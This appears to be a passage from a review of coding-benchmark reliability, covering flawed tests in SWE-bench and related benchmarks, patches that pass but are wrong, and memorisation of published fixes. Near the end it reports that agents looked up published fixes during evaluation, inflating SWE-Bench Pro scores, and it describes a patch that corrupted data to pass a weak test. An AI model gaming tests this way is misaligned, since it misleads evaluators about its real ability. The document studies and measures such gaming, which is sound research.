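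A small check by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests the problem is much less common. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 18%. METR also asked whether the maintainers would accept the patch into the project, which requires more than fixing the bug.

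### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's second audit, in July 2026, covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter used the prompts, tests and models' attempts to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents then investigated each of these in its own environment, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks. The agents and researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so both counts may be too low.

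The four faults are easy to find in Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from the OpenLibrary project that calls for one space where the hidden test requires two. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with low-coverage tests. The model has to add a cache, which stores results for later use, but the tests check only error handling, so a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

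#### Passing a broken task

The best score on Pro had risen to 80.3% by the time of the audit, or about 587 of 731 tasks. But only 531 tasks remain without the 200 that the agents and researcher judged broken, and only 482 without the engineers' 249. Even if the model passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least

- 587 − 531 = 56 broken tasks, by the agents' count;
- 587 − 482 = 105 broken tasks, by the engineers' count.

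Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69, the engineers named low coverage more often than any other fault. At least 36 of the passes were therefore on tasks where they named a different fault most often.

A model can pass an overly strict test by making the same choice as the developer, which is quite likely if it follows the project's conventions. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged four Verified tasks for requiring details such as a particular error message or order of items, and nearly all the leading submissions passed them anyway. A model may also have memorized the original fix in training or copied it during the evaluation. Some of the tasks may not be broken. The two reviews must differ on at least 49 tasks, since their totals differ by that many.

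OpenAI didn't publish its label for each task, so outsiders can't work out how many of the broken tasks a model passed or what it scored on the rest.

#### An earlier warning and a repair

The startup Datacurve had criticised Pro's tests in May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve took 30 random tasks, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge the results. By that model's verdicts, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The sample was small, no person checked the verdicts, and Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. But OpenAI's audit two months later reached a similar conclusion.

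Scale AI has since published a revision of Pro with Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues report that it repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. Together these are about two thirds of the tasks, but not all of them had unfair tests, because many of the repairs only changed scripts that run the tests or read their results. The main fault in 190 tasks (26%) was unstated requirements, contradictions between prompt and tests, or insufficient tests. That share is close to OpenAI's lower figure.

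Where a prompt didn't match its tests, they rewrote the prompt and left the tests alone. If the tests were at fault, they usually dropped the task. One rewritten prompt was for listing the applications on a Mac. Under the old prompt, models had to keep names exactly as they found them, so they reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`. After the prompt was changed to require removing the ending, all five systems solved the task, which none had solved before. They checked each rewritten prompt by having a second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference fix, write a solution that passed the tests.

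Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, so most of the strongest models' earlier failures on Pro probably had little to do with their ability. However, a prompt that lists everything the tests check is even less like an ordinary bug report than Pro's original prompts were.

### Wrong repairs that pass

The opposite error, accepting a wrong repair, inflates scores. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 plausible patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer changed in the original pull request. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

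They then had a language model write new tests to find differences between each patch and the reference fix. It found some in 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). Wang and colleagues estimate from this that about 11% of all the plausible patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points. With two thirds of the sample uncertain, the true figure could be much higher.

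One of the wrong patches is for sympy-22714. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but its check for them also rejected ordinary points when a user turned off automatic evaluation. The reference fix corrects the check. The agent's patch skips it whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy accepts ordinary points again but also accepts imaginary ones. The benchmark's tests don't include an imaginary point with evaluation off.

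In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for half of SWE-bench Verified. They had language models write subtly wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then add tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

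New tests can be unfair too. In django-10973, the issue is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program by a method that accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. Yu and colleagues added a test with a non-text password, which rejected 25 patches that lacked this conversion. But Yu and colleagues describe the issue as a request to reorganise the code, with no mention of such passwords, so the test may require something that a model had no reason to consider. On the top 30 Verified submissions, loosening the tests with changes written by language models raises scores by up to 12 points, and tightening them the same way lowers scores by an average of about 15.

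In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by deriving tests from the prompt. A model lists what the prompt requires, looks for requirements that a passing repair may have missed, and writes a test for each. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the repair fails it. A second model then discards any test that requires more than the prompt does.

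| Study | Benchmark | Passing repairs examined | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 877 | About 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 11,041 | 19.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |

The three results for Verified come from different agents and different methods, so the range of 8% to 20% doesn't reflect disagreement alone. The higher rates on Pro and DeepSWE are partly expected, because larger tasks have more requirements to miss and a single failed test makes a repair count as wrong.

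Project maintainers reject even more patches. In METR's main study, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. After allowing for that, METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests. They rejected patches for poor style as well as bugs, so the estimate doesn't measure how many repairs were wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and unlike human contributors, they had no chance to respond to comments.

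### Tasks written by experts

One response to these problems is to write new tests instead of taking them from project histories. DeepSWE has 113 tasks that people wrote from scratch for 91 existing projects. According to Epoch AI, its hand-written tests check what the program does, not how the programmer wrote it. In Datacurve's own audit of DeepSWE, the tests accepted wrong solutions 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time.

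Yao and colleagues' figure of 43.5% is very hard to reconcile with Datacurve's 0.3%, even though Datacurve's rate probably counts failed attempts as well as passing ones. Datacurve's judge assessed whether a patch solved the problem, whereas Yao and colleagues searched for any requirement that it broke. Some of the faults they found are minor, such as one that appears only when a program assigns a list to a reversed copy of itself, but some patches are plainly wrong. Tests written by experts can evidently have low coverage too. In one task, the tests check only that one piece of compressed data is shorter than another, and a model's patch cut off the end of the first piece to make it one byte shorter than the second, which made the data invalid.

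Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source maintainers for its FrontierCode benchmark, and each spent over 40 hours per task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The maintainers wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for grading each solution. A solution that fails any criterion marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Tests check some of the criteria, and a language model judges others, such as readability.

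A rubric's author checks it for flaws by writing a wrong solution designed to pass and a correct solution that differs from the reference. For some tasks, a language model also adapts the tests to each solution, for example by renaming a function. This would have solved the problem with `get_annotation`, but the model could change a test too much.

Rubrics can also reject code that works. One task asks for a single C++ function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, but the code fails one of the rubric's blockers because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. A maintainer might well object to that, but the code is correct under DebugBench's definition of a repair.

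Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds criteria for thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model has to fix both. This can look like the fault in sympy-18199, where the tests covered problems that the issue left out, but a careful programmer could find the second copy of the bug by reading the code. The maintainers still have to decide what a careful programmer would notice.

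The best model on FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5% in October 2026, so the benchmark can still separate leading models. But neither FrontierCode nor DeepSWE mainly tests bug fixing. FrontierCode includes performance improvements and other work, and VentureBeat reports that relatively few DeepSWE tasks involve locating bugs.

### Who checks the benchmarks

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI stopped recommending first Verified and then Pro without publishing labels for individual tasks. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish

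- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed;
- which unstated details the tests require;
- what the builders did to keep solutions from leaking;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared that score only with its own earlier model's, and didn't disclose what the tasks were.

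Nearly everyone who builds or criticises these benchmarks has a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI sells models that the benchmarks rank. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its support for Pro in the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's coding agent had done badly on Pro. The Decoder reports that the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76 when the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking in June. Scale AI provides evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark when it criticised Pro, and Cognition includes its own model, SWE-2, in the FrontierCode results.

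These interests don't make the findings wrong. Scale AI's own revision confirmed many of OpenAI's complaints, and when Cognition introduced the harder version, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among the eight models listed. But the interests are a good reason to want outside checks, which depend on access. Datacurve published DeepSWE's tasks and the models' attempts, which let Yao and colleagues challenge its claims about the tests. Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't do a similar audit without its cooperation.

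## Repairs the models have already seen

A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or their fixes appear in a model's training data. A model that has seen a fix may reproduce it without working out what was wrong, so its score is a poor guide to how it would do on a new bug. Renzullo and colleagues warned in 2024 that the most popular repair benchmarks were not designed for machine learning. Outsiders usually can't remove the overlap, because companies rarely disclose their training data, and anyone who builds on a finished model starts with whatever it has already learned.

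### How a fix reaches a model

Most fixes probably enter the training data as part of ordinary public code. Companies train models on recent copies of public projects, and when developers correct a bug, the corrected lines usually stay in the project for years. A model can therefore be trained on a fix even if its training data doesn't include the benchmark or anything labelled as a fix.

*BenchChecker* reports that The Stack v2, a huge public collection of training code that ends in September 2023, contains 78.9% of the fixes for SWE-bench Verified, 71.8% for Defects4J and 67.0% for BugsInPy. For roughly 10% of the Java bugs, the project had since dropped or rewritten the fix, but the collection still had an older copy containing it. The count depends on the definition of leakage. A search for duplicates in the training data of one model, StarCoder, put the leakage of SWE-bench Verified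 at 10.6%.

Fixes also spread through release notes, blog posts, research papers and the benchmark's own files. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task, django-14725, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

How a model may have seen a repair depends on where the bug comes from. If the bug was mined from an open-source project, its fix is public. If it comes from a submission to a programming problem, the model may never have seen the faulty program, but accepted solutions to the same problem are online, and any of them would pass the tests. An inserted bug can be new even though the original code is public. DebugBench inserted bugs into LeetCode solutions and SWE-smith into code from GitHub projects, so a model that has memorized the original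 code only has to restore it.

### Measuring familiarity

If a model's developers publish its weights, researchers can measure how predictable the model finds a file. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a file of N tokens, the average negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens).

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, calculated models' average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token on the corrected files in several benchmarks. An NLL of 0 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. CodeGen-Multi, a model from 2022, averaged 0.15 on Defects4J, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86% (e^−0.15). On Java projects from 2024, its NLL was 5.63 times as high, which corresponds to about 43% per token. Given the start of one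 corrected Defects4J function, the model reproduced the next lines exactly, including the comments.

Llama 3.1 showed far fewer signs of memorisation. For the 70-billion-parameter version, GitBug-Java was only slightly less predictable than Defects4J, with an NLL 1.27 times as high. Ramos and colleagues think newer models memorise less because they train on far more data.

A new benchmark can still contain old fixes. CodeGen-Multi also predicted the files in SWE-bench Lite unusually well. The benchmark came out in 2023, after the model, but some of its fixes date from 2017.

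These measures work better for projects than for individual fixes. *BenchChecker* tried four methods of this type on three models with known training data. The methods were often good at identifying which projects a model had seen, but about as accurate as guessing for individual fixes. A fix may be too small to affect the measure. For example, one fix in the astronomy library Astropy replaces the number `1` with the variable `right`, and the measure is nearly the same for the code before and after the change.

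### Asking models what they remember

The companies behind closed models don't usually release the probabilities, so researchers ask the models questions instead. For its February 2026 probe, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task, its reference fix and 15 turns to try different approaches. Another model judged how much information each answer contained that the questions had not given away.

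All three models recalled something:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the number of a Django task. It reproduced details of the problem statement and the corrected rule for valid usernames.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** named the file and method that an Astropy fix had changed, and quoted the four lines of code that the fix removed, along with the comment above them.
- **GPT-5.2** received part of a Django issue about logging in without a username. It produced the new condition, `if username is None or password is None`.

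The Gemini example is the most convincing because the model was given so little information. The lines Claude quoted were in Astropy before the fix, so quoting them mainly shows that it had memorized the project's code. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference fix, but the model put the condition too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name, so its version would reject some valid users. Still, the hint mentioned only the username, so the check for a missing password probably came from memory.

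OpenAI published these examples without saying how many tasks each model recalled. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did a similar experiment with human judges, who revealed each issue to the model a little at a time. Every model they tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, counting tasks where it only named the right file or function. Each model recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

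Another approach is to ask for something the model shouldn't be able to work out. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the issue and asked which files were faulty. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model named every file that needed changing for 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but for only 12% to 17% in three sets of issues from other popular Python projects.

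Part of that gap probably arises instead because the fixes in the January 2025 set involve more files than those in Verified, which makes it harder to name them all. When Claude also had a list of the project's files, it named at least one right file for 83.6% of the Verified tasks and 87.2% of the newer ones. Without the list, however, it did so for 72.8% of the Verified tasks and only 34.9% of the newer ones. Claude could evidently reproduce the layout of the Verified projects unusually well, whether or not it had memorized the fixes.

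*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) treats answers that stay the same across separate sessions as a sign of memorisation, on the theory that a model's answers will vary if it is reasoning. This method could easily flag a simple bug as memorised, because nearly any competent model would repair `largest` by deleting the `- 1` every time.

### Comparing seen and unseen fixes

A model may be unable to recall a fix it has seen, or may recall it but not need it to repair the bug. Researchers can find out how much contamination raises a model's score by comparing its results on fixes it has probably seen with its results on the rest. *BenchChecker* does this in two stages.

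The first stage tests whether the model was trained on a project. The model is given pieces of the project's code and has to predict the next word, which is always one that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. Suppose a model would get 10% of such words right in a project it had never seen. Its chance of getting at least 6 out of 20 right in such a project would be about 1%, so that result would be good evidence that the project was in the training data.

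In the second stage, a fix counts as seen if it was still in the project when the model's training data ended. Every closed model passed the first stage for every project, so the results for these models depended only on the second stage.

The method was fairly accurate on three open models with known training data. *BenchChecker* then applies it to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. The top entry, ByteDance's agent TRAE running Doubao-Seed-Code, resolved 394 of the 500 tasks, or 78.8%. It resolved 130 of the 174 tasks with unseen fixes, or 74.7%.

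A model that relied mainly on recall should have done far worse on the unseen fixes. The fall of 4.1 percentage points is small enough to be chance, and most of it comes from the mix of tasks. Of the 174 tasks, 14% would take a programmer one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full set. The last column of this table uses the published counts to estimate each score on unseen fixes if the mix of difficulty had stayed the same:

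| Model and agent | All 500 tasks | Unseen fixes | Unseen fixes, same mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-Code, TRAE | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4, its best entry | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |

Among the ten leading entries, the top one had the smallest relative fall in score, and Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands had the largest. After adjusting for the mix of difficulty, the top entry's score fell by about one point and Claude Sonnet 4's by about five. GPT-4 lost a third of its score even after this adjustment, so recall seems to have mattered more for older models.

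*BenchChecker* concludes that models depend more on memory for harder bugs. On the tasks of one to four hours, all ten leading entries had a relative fall of at least 20%. But only 21 to 25 of those tasks had unseen fixes, and the ten entries attempted largely the same ones, so their results aren't independent.

The comparison may also understate the effect of recall. Most of the "unseen" fixes are old ones that developers later removed or rewrote, and a model's training data could still include them in an earlier copy of the project, a discussion of the issue or the benchmark's own files.

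### Rewriting known bugs

Researchers can also change the text of a faulty program without changing what it does. If a model repairs the original but not the rewritten version, it may have seen the original in training.

*HEJ-Robust* (Rabbi and Yang, 2026) contains 1,450 rewritten programs made from the bugs in HumanEval-Java. Some rewrites turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and others renamed a variable. Renaming one local variable roughly halved the share of bugs that five small models repaired in ten attempts. For one version of CodeT5, the share fell from 24.8% to 12.3%.

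But Jiang and colleagues tested these models when they created HumanEval-Java, so the models could not have remembered the bugs. A model can therefore fail on rewritten code just because it is sensitive to small changes, which is a problem for every test of this kind.

Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *BloomAPR*, tested two repair tools on 217 bugs from Defects4J, each with three models from 2023 and 2024. They compared four versions of the bugs:

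| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| The original bugs | The tools passed the tests on 54% to 82% |
| The same bugs with variables and functions renamed | The share repaired fell by between 37% and 64% of its original value |
| New short programs with the same causes | The tools passed the tests on more bugs than in the original set |
| Similar bugs inserted into other projects | The tools passed the tests on 13% to 41% |

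The models had certainly seen Defects4J, since they could describe some of its bugs when given only the bug numbers. But the tools reproduced the exact reference fix for only 7% to 23% of the original bugs. Counting only exact matches could miss fixes that a model remembered but wrote differently.

The other results don't point clearly to recall either. Some of the new names were deliberately misleading or meaningless, which would slow down a human programmer too. The tools did best on the new programs, which no model could have seen, presumably because they were short and simple. (Many of the passing repairs that Ma and colleagues inspected there were wrong.)

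A fairer test needs a comparison group of rewritten bugs that the models are unlikely to have seen. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used natural-looking rewrites of bugs from Defects4J and the newer GitBug-Java. On Defects4J, the success rates of seven models fell by between 4.1% (GPT-4o) and 16.0% (a small Llama 3.1). The falls were smaller on GitBug-Java, and they tended to be larger when the original code was more predictable to the model. These results are better evidence of recall, and they suggest that its effect is modest.

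Chen and colleagues altered whole projects from SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the issue, rewrote the code near the bug, changed the order of functions and renamed files and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Scores fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but it was tested on 300 tasks chosen for their strong signs of leakage.

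Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It resolved 19 (17.27%) with or without the rewriting. This test is too small to support their conclusion that rewriting doesn't make tasks harder. If rewriting had lowered the model's score by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have resolved 14 or 15 tasks instead of 19, and chance could easily hide a drop that small.

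Most of the drop on Verified came from the new names, and rewording the issue made almost no difference. Renaming stops a model from using any memory of the fix, but also useful knowledge that an experienced Django programmer would have, such as what a `QuerySet` is and where Django keeps it. The result therefore matters most to people who want to know how a model would do on an unfamiliar private project.

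### Defences, and why they wear out

The simplest defence is to use only bugs newer than the models' training data. DebugBench, ConDefects and GitBug-Java all did this, but it works only until companies release models trained on newer data. De Koning and colleagues describe the GitBug-Java bugs, which date from 2023, as later than the training cut-offs of the models they tested. But those models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose cut-off Prathifkumar and colleagues give as November 2024.

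Some benchmarks, such as SWE-rebench, therefore keep adding new tasks, which lets researchers test each model using only tasks that appeared after its release. Because the tasks keep changing, scores from different months are hard to compare. With the same agent, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on the SWE-rebench tasks from March 2026. It is unknown how much of that gap comes from recall and how much from harder tasks.

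Private tasks, like those in FrontierCode and part of SWE-Bench Pro, should stay unseen for longer, at the cost of outside audits.

For public benchmarks, OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that let companies find the files and remove them from training data. These measures don't keep the fix in the original project out of training data. Companies can also leave suspicious tasks out of their scores, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.7 on three SWE-bench benchmarks, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). Rewritten programs can be different in every test, but as the results above show, the rewriting may itself make a task harder.

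None of this helps if the agent can find the answer during the test, and some agents have looked up the published fix. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, gives figures from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. When Cursor blocked such look-ups, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 dropped from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Blocking may also have removed some legitimate help, but the first two drops are larger than most of the estimates for recall from training.

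### How much of a score is recall?

OpenAI argues that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly depend on how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The probes show that leading models have memorized parts of it, but not that the models needed what they had memorized to pass.

A low repair rate is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the fixes, because models remember only some of what they see. *ASAD* argues that models with memorised fixes would have repaired close to 100% of the bugs in its tests on Defects4J, where the best rate was only 32.5%. However, *BenchChecker* found 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all ten leading entries failed despite having probably seen the fix, most often because they looked for the bug in the wrong place.

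Strong models still resolve most tasks when the fix is probably unseen or the project has been rewritten, which is the better evidence against the harsher view. Estimates of how much recall adds to SWE-bench Verified scores mostly range from about 1 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the method. Recall is therefore probably a small part of any score above 70%. It may be a much larger part of older models' scores, especially on Defects4J.

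However, OpenAI's claim is about recent gains, and it could still be true. In the six months before its audit, the best score on Verified rose by only 30 tasks. GPT-5.2 alone solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including the one that required `edit_only`. When the tests require something the issue leaves out, remembering the original fix may be the easiest way to pass. A lead of a few points near the top of the leaderboard could therefore come entirely from recall, even if most of the score does not.
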